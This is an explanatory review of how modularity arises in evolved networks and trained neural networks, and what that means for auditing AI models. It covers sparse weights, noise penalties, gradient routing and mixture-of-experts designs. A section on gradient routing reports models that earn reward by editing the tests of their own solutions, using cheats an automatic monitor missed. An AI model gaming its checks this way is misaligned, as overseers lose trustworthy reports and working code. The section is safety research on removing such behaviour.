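A penalty on connections favors sparse networks, and sparse networks tend to get high Q scores whatever they do. Espinosa-Soto (2018) showed this in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* by comparing 3,000 random networks of ten units and 20 connections with 3,000 that had ten units and 50 connections. None had evolved to do anything. The average Q was 0.278 for the sparse networks and 0.135 for the dense ones, after a search for the best way to divide each network into clusters. Random wiring is uneven, and the uneven patches look more like clusters in a sparse network.

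To remove this effect, Espinosa-Soto compared each network with rewired copies that had the same number of connections:

Q_N = (Q − average Q of the copies) / (standard deviation of the copies' Q)

A score of 0 means that the network is no more clustered than expected by chance. Both groups of random networks averaged close to 0. This Q_N differs from the normalised score that Kashtan and Alon used, although both subtract the chance level.

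Espinosa-Soto applied this stricter test to 12 real gene networks that control development in plants and animals, and all 12 had a positive Q_N. If each were equally likely to fall above or below zero, the chance of all 12 being positive would be 1 in 4,096. Sparseness therefore does not fully explain their clusters, though a few of the networks were only slightly more clustered than expected by chance.

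Clune and colleagues also found that random networks with low connection costs tend to be more modular. They took this as one reason a connection cost works, while Espinosa-Soto treats it as a bias to remove before looking for other causes. Both readings are reasonable, because sparseness can cause clusters to form without giving them separate functions. The bias matters most for the comparison of 0.42 with 0.18. It can't by itself explain why so many of the networks with low connection costs had single units with the exact sub-answers.

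An experiment on a different task separates those sub-answers from Q more directly. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) evolved networks to compute a nested formula with eight inputs. The natural solution applies AND to neighbouring pairs of inputs, then XOR to pairs of those results, then AND to the two that remain. They counted a network as solving one of these steps if a threshold on some unit's activation always separated the cases where the correct result was 1 from those where it was 0. Such a unit may still pass on extra information, because its activation can vary on each side of the threshold.

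Networks selected for performance and low connection cost solved more of the steps than networks selected for performance alone, and across all the networks, Q correlated closely with the share of steps solved. The researchers then selected for high performance, low connection cost and low Q together. These networks had Q scores as low as the networks selected for performance alone, but they solved more of the steps and adapted faster to a new formula. Mengistu and colleagues attribute this to hierarchy, meaning that the networks combined simple results into more complex ones. An auditor who used Q to decide which networks to examine in parts would have skipped these networks, even though they contained more intermediate answers to check.

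Networks can also become sparse without an explicit penalty on connections, depending on how mutations work. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo et al., 2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a weight with mutations that multiply the weight by a random number. Addition seldom produced sparse or modular networks, but multiplication did when the goal was modular. This is probably because multiplication changes a tiny weight only slightly, so a connection that has almost disappeared tends to stay that way, whereas addition readily restores it.

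Removing connections at random is not enough to make a network modular. Clune and colleagues made mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one, without selecting for low connection cost, and the networks became neither sparser nor more modular.

### Genes that work in more than one tissue

Modules that evolve through modularly varying goals last only while the environment keeps changing, which makes it hard to explain modularity in body structures whose tasks have stayed much the same for millions of years. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes that modules can arise without continuing change when the same genes have to produce different but partly overlapping patterns of activity in different parts of one body.

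Their simulated networks had ten genes, each either on or off, which activated or repressed one another until the pattern of on and off genes stopped changing. In each of 200 populations, the researchers spent 500 generations selecting for one pattern. They then spent another 1,500 generations selecting for networks that could produce both that pattern and a second one, depending on their starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states.

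Structural modularity rose in most populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and a normalised score rose from −0.1 to 0.7. The clusters also tended to match the division between the five genes that stayed the same and the five that changed. They lasted for at least 10,000 further generations while the selection criteria stayed the same.

Interference between the two sets explains the result. Suppose gene A has to be on in both tissues, while gene B has to be on in one and off in the other. If A depends mainly on B, A will switch off in the second tissue when B does. If B depends strongly on A, B will tend to stay on in both. Selection therefore works against connections between the two sets but not within them.

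When all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, modularity did not rise, although the networks still evolved to produce both. This fits the arms race between hosts and parasites, where the pattern also reversed completely. Adding a third pattern split the genes that changed together into more, smaller sets, and the networks formed more modules.

Espinosa-Soto later tested a division predicted in advance instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. This is stronger evidence because a search will find some clusters in any network. In networks with about 30 of 100 possible connections, selection for the second pattern raised the predicted division's score from −0.14 to 2.57 standard deviations relative to randomly rewired networks. With about 70 connections, the score still rose, from 0.07 to 1.29, but fewer populations produced both patterns. Espinosa-Soto concluded that sparseness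 is neither necessary nor sufficient for modules in gene networks, but that it strengthens the effect of selection that already favours them.

These experiments measured structure and compared it with which genes change together. Each set of genes is a good candidate for separate study, because its genes mostly depend on one another. But an auditor would have no simple function to check the set against. "These five genes stay the same in both tissues" describes when the genes are active but not what they contribute to the tissue.

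### Whether modularity is what helps

The explanations so far often rely on the idea that modules help organisms adapt more easily. Biologists usually mean modularity in how genes affect traits, which differs from clustering in a network. In an example from Wagner and Altenberg (1996), changing where the fruit-fly gene *eyeless* is active can change the eye's place in the body while preserving the relationships among the eye's parts. This resembles causal modularity.

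Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the advantages biologists have credited to modularity depend on mutations producing variation that lines up with the changes selection favours, rather than on modularity itself. Modularity can make this alignment easier, but it isn't sufficient.

A simple case shows the difference. Let x and y be increases in the length of an animal's upper and lower jaws. Longer jaws help it catch prey, but the two must match, so that

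fitness = x + y − 10(x − y)²

If each gene affects only one jaw, a mutation that lengthens the upper jaw by 0.5 changes fitness by 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. A gene that lengthens both jaws by 0.5 raises fitness by 1. Separate genes are more modular but make it harder for longer jaws to evolve. They would be better if the animal needed a longer upper jaw and an unchanged lower one.

Altenberg's argument helps explain why the low-cost retina networks adapted so quickly. The switch from AND to OR kept both detectors useful and changed only how their outputs had to be combined, so it matched the networks' existing division into modules. A new goal that depended on patterns across the middle of the image would not have matched that division, and the modules might then have been no help or even a hindrance.

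Auditors face a similar problem. A part that makes one behaviour convenient to change may be a poor unit to examine when auditing another. Two separate detectors make it easy to check each side of the retina, but no easier to check for a fault in how the combiner uses their outputs.

### Adaptable networks and checkable ones

In most of these experiments, selection acted on a network's performance and, in some, on its connection cost. The ability to adapt quickly mattered only indirectly, through its effect on a network's descendants. None of these pressures requires a network to be as modular as possible. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) reports that when networks were evolved to predict chaotic systems, they settled at an intermediate level of structural modularity.

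Selection for performance also fails to remove stray connections that don't affect the network's answers. Suppose a right-hand pixel slightly changes the left detector's output, but the combiner gives the same answer either way. The network is still right on all 256 images, so removing the connection would not improve its performance. An auditor who wants to check the detector separately still has to account for that pixel.

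A connection cost is more useful here because it applies to every connection, including harmless ones, and so favours designs with no connections at all between some parts. But it also penalises connections that would make a sub-answer easier to read, and a design with few connections may use one part for two jobs. *Buchnera*'s merged pathways save enzymes in this way.

Modularly varying goals are supposed to separate sub-problems that recur in new combinations, so they give little reason to expect a module for a function that stays the same. Parter and colleagues found that energy metabolism, which every species needs in every habitat, was less modular than other parts of the metabolic network. A function that the environment has always required in the same form may therefore be among the hardest for an auditor to isolate.

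Adaptation also requires much less of a network than an audit does, because selection discards harmful mutations, whereas an auditor cannot discard the bad cases. A population needs only one helpful mutation to start adapting, even if most of the others are harmful. In the adaptation test by Clune and colleagues, each network began with 1,000 copies that could mutate in different ways.

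## Training pressures that let modules form

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent instead of evolution, adjusting every weight in whichever direction reduces the loss. If the loss measures only error on the training examples, modules rarely form. Researchers have therefore added general pressures, such as noise or a limit on the number of connections, and let modules form without specifying them in advance.

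### Why ordinary training does not separate functions

Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden units. In a separate design, each hidden unit carries one input. In a mixed design, the hidden units carry

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

and the output units undo the mixing:

x₁ = (u + v)/√2 and x₂ = (u − v)/√2

Both designs are right for every input, so they have the same training error. Mixed designs are far more common, because a network could rotate the two inputs by any angle and rotate them back later, and only multiples of 90 degrees keep them separate. Gradient descent starts from random weights, so it will almost always end at a mixed design.

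### Noise that grows with activation

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network on four unrelated functions at once. Each output depended on one input, so y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂) and so on. The functions were random curves, and the inputs varied independently between −2 and 2. The network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 32 units.

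During training, the researchers added random noise to each unit's activation h, with variance σ²|h|^α. If α is 0, the variance is constant (additive noise). If α is 1, the variance is proportional to the activation's magnitude, roughly as in some real neurons (Poisson noise). If α is 2, the standard deviation is proportional to the activation's magnitude (multiplicative noise).

Modules were counted with a form of spectral clustering, in which each separate cluster produces one eigenvalue near 0. The weights formed four clusters, one per function, with Poisson or multiplicative noise, but the functions stayed mixed with additive noise or no noise.

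The reason lies in how noise reaches the output. If w_ij is the weight from hidden unit j to output i, noise in unit j shifts that output by w_ij times the noise. The average extra squared error is therefore

σ² Σ w_ij² |h_j|^α

With additive noise, the activation drops out, leaving σ² Σ w_ij², which is weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotating the hidden activations, and rotating the outgoing weights to compensate, leaves that sum unchanged. In the copying example, the sum is 2 for both designs, because the mixed design has four outgoing weights of 1/√2 and the separate design has two weights of 1.

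Multiplicative noise makes the penalty depend on activations as well, but this still isn't enough to make modules form in a linear network. If the inputs are independent and average zero, a unit's average squared activation is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights. That sum is 1 for every hidden unit in either design. Qian and colleagues found that linear networks stayed mixed under multiplicative noise.

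ReLU units break the tie because they cannot output negative numbers. Suppose both inputs range evenly from 0 to 1. Then v can fall to −0.71, so a single ReLU unit can represent it only with a bias of 0.71. That bias makes the unit's activation larger, and therefore noisier, on every input. The table compares the penalties, omitting constants shared by both designs.

| Noise and network | What the penalty multiplies | Separate design | Mixed design |
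| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | Squared outgoing weights only | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplicative, linear units | Squared outgoing and squared incoming weights | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplicative, ReLU units, inputs from 0 to 1 | Squared outgoing weights and squared activations | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Poisson, linear units, one input active at a time | Squared outgoing weights and absolute incoming weights | 2 | 2.83 |

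A third hidden unit could carry the negative values of v and bring the mixed design down to 0.67. But the separate design could use a third unit to carry a second copy of x₁ and average out some of the noise, which would bring it down to 0.5.

The last row is a special case in which even a linear network separates its inputs, and Qian and colleagues confirmed it by simulation. They have no exact formula for deep non-linear networks, so the evidence for those is experimental. Units whose output flattens at high inputs, such as tanh units, produced weaker modules, as their approximate analysis predicted.

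The ReLU example also shows why the training data matter. The unit for v needs its full bias because x₁ can be 0 while x₂ is 1. If that combination never occurred, a smaller bias would be enough and mixing would incur a smaller penalty. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves this more generally. In a model that penalises activity, the best representation separates the variables if every combination of their extreme values occurs, even if the variables are correlated. Two functions could therefore stay mixed simply because the training set lacked some extreme combinations.

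### What the noise can and cannot do

Noise also makes training slower and less accurate. In small networks, stronger noise gave clearer modules but larger errors, and σ = 0.1 was close to the best balance. Qian and colleagues therefore replaced the noise with a fixed penalty, the product of squared outgoing weights and squared activations summed over all layers. This penalty also produced modules. Penalising activations alone did too, but it left some units permanently inactive.

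Dropout at a rate of 5% also produced modules. Switching a unit off causes an error as large as its activation, so dropout acts like multiplicative noise. This noise could explain the earlier finding that dropout makes networks more clustered. Another possible explanation is the groups of near-identical units that Lange and colleagues found.

Tasks that require some mixing showed that the penalty did not simply force four clusters on every layer. When the second and third inputs had to be combined before the functions were applied, the first layer formed three clusters and the later layers formed four. When the combination came after the functions, the earlier layers formed four clusters and only the last layer mixed them.

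Noise during training may help auditors most by discouraging influences that cancel out. An ordinary network can compute y₁ = f₁(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄), where g is zero because several routes cancel. Noise disturbs the cancellation, so training with it favors removing routes that selection for correct answers alone would leave in place. But the penalty on a stray connection depends on the square of its weight, so the pressure fades as the weight shrinks and never makes it exactly zero.

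The need for data is a more serious limit. To learn that y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, a network needs training points close enough together to show how the output changes in each direction. If there are D inputs with range L, and points must lie within a cube of width Δ to be informative, the number of examples needed is roughly

N ≈ βD(L/Δ)^D

where β is a constant greater than 1. If Δ is a quarter of the range, going from four inputs to eight multiplies N by 2 × 4⁴ = 512. Experiments with different numbers of inputs showed the same exponential growth. A learner that knew the division in advance could treat the task as D separate problems and would need only about as many examples as for one.

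### Making long connections expensive

A connection cost produced clusters in evolved networks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied a similar cost during gradient training. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. Each network chose moves in a small grid world, where it had to either reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or go to the correct one of two keys.

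The researchers gave every unit a position and penalised each weight w by log(d|w| + 1), where d grows with the connection's length. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. At d = 1, the penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2. From time to time, the training program also swapped the positions of units in the same layer if that lowered the penalty. These swaps let useful connections become short without changing what the network computes. The networks were less modular without the swaps.

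After training, the researchers pruned the weakest weights and briefly trained the network again without the penalty. Separate modules had formed for different axes of movement, such as left–right and up–down. In the obstacle tasks, a strong enough penalty made the modules fully independent. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, because both needed it.

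An algorithm then located the modules without being told how many to find, and the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. In one network, disabling a module cut up and down moves by 95%. In a less heavily penalised network, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, while disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

This is evidence of separate functions, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. A module that contains the output units for left and right controls those moves whatever it computes, so an extreme negative value would probably suppress them. Two other results are stronger evidence. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module lowered the overall success rate without raising the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules still produced sensible actions. Reversing the sign of a module's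 parameters did more harm than disabling it. In one three-dimensional network, the average reward fell by 73% when the sign was reversed and by 36% when the module was disabled.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average reward was 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the two obstacle tasks and 0.8% lower in the key task. The networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters, and training took 17% longer.

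Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play the video game Pong. It formed only one module, but the simplified wiring showed a strong connection from the opponent's position. The opponent followed the ball, so the network could use the opponent's position to locate the ball, and it would have failed against an opponent that played differently. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network with little loss of performance. An auditor could find a fault like this even if the network isn't divided into modules, as long as the wiring is sparse enough to read.

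### Forcing most weights to zero

In the copying example, the separate design needs four non-zero weights and the mixed design needs eight, so a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights would rule out mixing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed such a limit on language models trained on Python code.

After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually reaching the final number halfway through training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The program also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be non-zero at many points in the model.

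The researchers tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

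In the circuit for quotation marks, one unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only nine of them. An auditor would have to explain the other 32 before treating the circuit as a module with a known interface.

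Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a new failure has much stronger support than a label that fits known examples.

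The researchers also tested whether each signal in a circuit could be rounded to one of two values. It often could, but not always. In the bracket circuit, one signal distinguishes between being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. A contract that treated this signal as a yes-or-no answer would lose some of that information.

Sparse connections alone do not create separate modules. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes neurons with a few dozen connections each. If each neuron connects to 24 others, one neuron can reach up to 24³ = 13,824 others in three steps, so nearly every part of the model may still be able to influence nearly every later part.

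The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

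Researchers can train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest doing this only for a narrow subject, such as deception, to limit the compute needed.

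### Circuits the model may not use

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the whole model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher's replication of the experiments on models trained on simple stories, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also shows that the search can find circuits for things the model doesn't do.

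In one test, the researcher looked for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about ten.

In another test, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names. The search used only sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

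The researcher replaced removed activations with zeros, instead of the averages Gao and colleagues had used, because zeros gave smaller circuits. Averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 units for the simple pronoun task. The researcher blames the search method and does not judge sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They remove one weight, record where in a body of text the predictions change, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it only elsewhere undoes at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half the text.

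| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that holds reliably on new text |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the same model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule specifies only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

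### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Limiting activations is easier than limiting weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could correctly predict 87% of the time whether the neuron would be active on a new example, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Reproducing a single prediction took a median of 12 neurons. In the example they describe most fully, 11 neurons gave 95% of the original probability for the next word, but removing them still left 20%, so other neurons could partly replace them.

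Another approach limits which outputs each part can change, but not what the part does. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) divides each feed-forward layer into 768 small networks called experts. For each word or part of a word, a router selects 38 experts, each of which can change only its own number in the layer's output. With nearly the same computing power per word, the model predicted text slightly better than a dense model, though a standard mixture of experts did better still. Descriptions of its outputs were also more specific. But the separation holds only within a layer, because attention and later layers can mix the outputs again.

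Groups of neurons that specialise may still depend on one another. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of neurons in image classifiers compete for inputs, and the groups specialised without being assigned specialities. Training with few groups active forced each to work by itself, while training with many active produced groups that specialised but relied on each other. An auditor who wants to test a group alone needs a model trained with few groups active.

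The methods differ in what they demonstrated and how large a model they reached:

| Pressure | Modularity shown | Were the boundaries known beforehand? | Largest model described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise or its penalty (Qian and colleagues) | Structural, matching the sub-tasks | The researchers knew the functions, but clustering found the units | Three hidden layers of 32 units in the main tests |
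| Distance penalty (Soligo and colleagues) | Structural, with some functional evidence | No | Two hidden layers of 32 units |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Functional, one task at a time | No, a search found each circuit | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Sparse activations (Korznikov and colleagues) | Functional, one prediction at a time | No, a search found each circuit | Five layers, with 8,192 neurons each in the main model |
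| Separate outputs (Mankash and colleagues) | Structural, within each layer | Yes, but not the functions | 274 million parameters |

### Training on the measure itself

A developer could skip these indirect pressures and reward a modularity score directly, as Golechha and colleagues did with clusterability. But training may then raise the score in ways that don't help an auditor. It could rescale the weights, as in the retina example, and the task loss would not penalize this because the outputs would stay the same.

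How much this matters depends on what the auditor infers from the score. If no paths connect two parts of the network, neither can influence the other, even if the developer trained the network to have no such paths. But clusterability is only indirect evidence that each cluster has its own function, and training the network to score well on it weakens that evidence.

The indirect pressures have loopholes too. A ReLU network can lower the multi-layer penalty of Qian and colleagues without becoming more modular, by shrinking all the weights into a layer and enlarging the weights out of it. But this rescaling would not affect the separate measure they used to judge modularity, because that measure first scales each unit's incoming weights to the same total size.

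Searching for modules after training can create the same problem. Soligo and colleagues' algorithm merges clusters to make them as isolated as possible and to match groups of units whose activations rise and fall together, so high isolation scores partly result from the search. Disabling the modules is a better test because the search did not use the results of that test to find them.

Gao and colleagues' comparison is fairer than a single score because they searched for the smallest circuits in both sparse and dense models, but nobody has shown that the sixteenfold difference would remain if the search also required circuits to be faithful. A commenter on the post about unfaithful circuits suggests removing randomly or adversarially chosen sets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, much as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights.

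An auditor can also keep some tests out of both the training and the search. The sentences with two names of the same gender were such a test, and they revealed flaws in circuits that had looked correct on every sentence used to find them. A test like this is no longer independent once the developer starts training on it.

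## Assigning functions to components in advance

Noise and sparsity can cause a network to develop specialized parts, but the developer finds out what each part does only afterwards. A developer can also assign functions beforehand, for example by reserving some weights for virology or by building a system from several smaller models. The auditor then receives a labelled list of parts and has to check whether the labels are accurate.

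### Routing what a network learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed limiting which weights each example can change. Suppose a developer wants to confine knowledge of virology to a small region of a network. Training on each example then has four steps:

1. The whole network processes the example and makes a prediction.
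2. The training algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error.
3. It multiplies each gradient by a number that depends on the example. For virology text, the number is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. For other text, it is 1 everywhere.
4. It adjusts the weights in proportion to the results, so virology text changes only the region.

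After training, the developer can delete the region, which ideally removes the knowledge of virology too. The multipliers affect only learning, so signals pass freely into and out of the region while the network runs.

A developer with a perfect label for every example could leave out the virology text. Gradient routing is more useful when labels are incomplete, because routing some examples tends to draw related knowledge into the same region. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one language model, they routed the token "California" (a token is a word or piece of a word) to one number in the activations that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

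A model with two weights shows how absorption can work. Suppose its output on virology text is r + f, the correct output is 1, both weights start at 0, and f is the removable one. A labelled example changes only f, while an unlabelled one changes both equally. If a fraction q of the examples have labels, r grows 1 − q times as fast as f. Learning stops when r + f = 1, so

r = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

With half the examples labelled, r ends at 1/3, and deleting f removes two-thirds of what the model learned. Filtering out the labelled half instead would not reduce what the model eventually learns, because training on the unlabelled half would bring r to the whole answer.

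### The first experiments

Cloud and colleagues tested directly for leaks in a small network that compressed images of digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other half, then trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the second half alone. The decoder could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. An auditor could run this kind of test on any part that is supposed to lack some information, although a more powerful decoder might still recover it.

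The researchers' largest model had 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units at first raised the average prediction loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its performance on virology text by training on two examples.

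After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on web text. On average (geometric mean), the model therefore gave the correct next token about 17% less probability in virology text and 3% less in web text. The routing had clearly separated some knowledge of virology, but the model retained a lot of it.

### Larger models and missing labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter by blocking changes to the weights themselves. The first method had blocked gradients at chosen activations, which let some changes through. The new method also switched the region off while the network ran on some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

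Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models of equal general ability trained without the biology articles, and even worse than a model trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. This is probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and routing can partly confine what the model learns from it to the reserved parts.

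Restoring the lost ability took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after ordinary training. General ability fell by as much as if the model had been trained with 5–6% less compute.

Shilov and colleagues also trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the permanent weights were trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

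In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) attached several removable modules to a shared core, so that a developer could offer virology knowledge to one customer and cybersecurity knowledge to another. They scored a model on each topic by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on average for topics whose modules were kept, and 0.61 for one topic whose module was removed. A model never trained on that topic scored 0.65, so general knowledge of language can account for the ability left after removal.

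In a larger test, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the training data had no labels, the score on removed topics was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. Routing produced all the versions in one training run, while training five filtered models separately took five times as much computing power. A simpler alternative, which trains small add-ons for a model that has never seen the restricted topics, worked about as well when all the labels were present, but did worse when labels were missing or several add-ons were active at once. Routing still matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest sizes only once.

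Inconsistent labels are another problem. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that isolates memorised passages by using the same neurons each time a passage recurs. The method works less well when half of the labels identifying passages are inconsistent.

### When the detector has a blind spot

In the Spanish test and the test with half the labels missing, the researchers left out labels at random. A real detector is more likely to miss some kinds of example than others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where models sometimes earn rewards by cheating. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned its solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat.

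Ward and colleagues added two sets of units, one of them removable, to a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. If a monitor caught a cheat, only the removable set learned from it. Otherwise both sets learned.

| Training method | Attempts that cheated afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Lower reward when the monitor catches a cheat | About 26%, by a method the monitor missed |
| Two sets of units without routing, one set then removed | About 22% |
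| Two sets of units with routing, the removable set then removed | Close to zero |

Before removal, the routed model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After removal, the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

The undetected kinds of cheating never became common in the routed model. Ward and colleagues suggest this was because the detectable cheat already earned the full reward, so the model had nothing to gain from the others. That explanation would not apply where an undetected cheat earns more reward than a detectable one.

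They also report that the method can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because training then has no honest solutions to reinforce. Useful skills can end up in the removable units, and the final model is often worse at its intended task than one trained with penalties. The researchers had to train the permanent units separately so that these units would work without the removable ones. Without that step, performance fell to almost zero in two of six toy tasks.

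When told to cheat on 99 programming tasks, a 32-billion-parameter routed model never did so once the module was removed. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that removing the module has a different effect from never training on cheating.

### What an auditor can conclude from removal

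The auditor knows which weights belong to a routed module because the developer chose them. The module's name describes the examples that trained it, but the auditor can't use the name to check whether the module's outputs are correct. The rest of the network may also have the same knowledge. In the main test by Roland and colleagues, half of the batches on restricted topics also updated the core, because some sharing makes the model more capable on those topics.

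Removing a module before release avoids one problem with the ablation tests described earlier, which damage a network to learn about the intact version. The developer releases the network without the module, so the auditor can test the system people will use and detect whether other parts compensate for the missing module. The auditor should also retrain the network briefly on the removed subject to see how quickly the ability returns.

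The full version is harder to audit because its module exchanges signals with the core, so auditors can't rely on checking the module alone.

### Experts and what they specialise in

Many large language models already contain experts, the small networks described earlier from which a router selects a few for each token. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router picks the highest-scoring experts in each feed-forward layer, and the layer adds their weighted outputs:

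y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's current activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that output, which is zero for experts the router does not select. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, selects 8 of 128 experts in each layer. Developers use this design to save computation, and they usually don't assign functions to the experts.

If one group of experts handled chemistry, an auditor worried about chemical weapons could concentrate on that group. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little sign of such groups in three models that answered exam questions in nine subject areas. In the layers they describe in detail, the same two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the router's weight, averaged over all subjects. Common words such as "which" and "the" tended to go to these experts, while technical terms were spread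 across many others.

The method may exaggerate the overlap. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's preferences only at the last token of each question. If every question ended with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, that shared wording would make the preferences look alike. They also suppressed the shared experts in one layer at a time, which reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so the drop doesn't establish that the shared experts have a special role.

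Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts do specialise, but in narrow operations such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. This could explain why different subjects share experts, since many subjects need the same operations.

Herbst and colleagues also tested how well single neurons could identify 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in ordinary models, especially when the router selected a smaller share of the experts. The comparison somewhat favours mixture models, because it took the best neuron from any expert and tested it only on the tokens the router had sent to that expert. Still, one mixture model beat an ordinary model with a similar total number of parameters.

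An auditor could check that an expert closes brackets, but a dangerous answer probably uses many such operations that harmless answers also need. Some designs therefore try to make experts specialise by subject. In *EMO* (2026), the router chooses one pool of experts for each document and selects every token's experts from that pool. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so groups of experts should come to specialise by subject without subject labels. The aim is to run one group alone for its subject.

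DEMix, an older design, assigns experts to subjects by label. Roland and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some subjects had little text, because it has no shared core, so each expert has to learn basic language separately.

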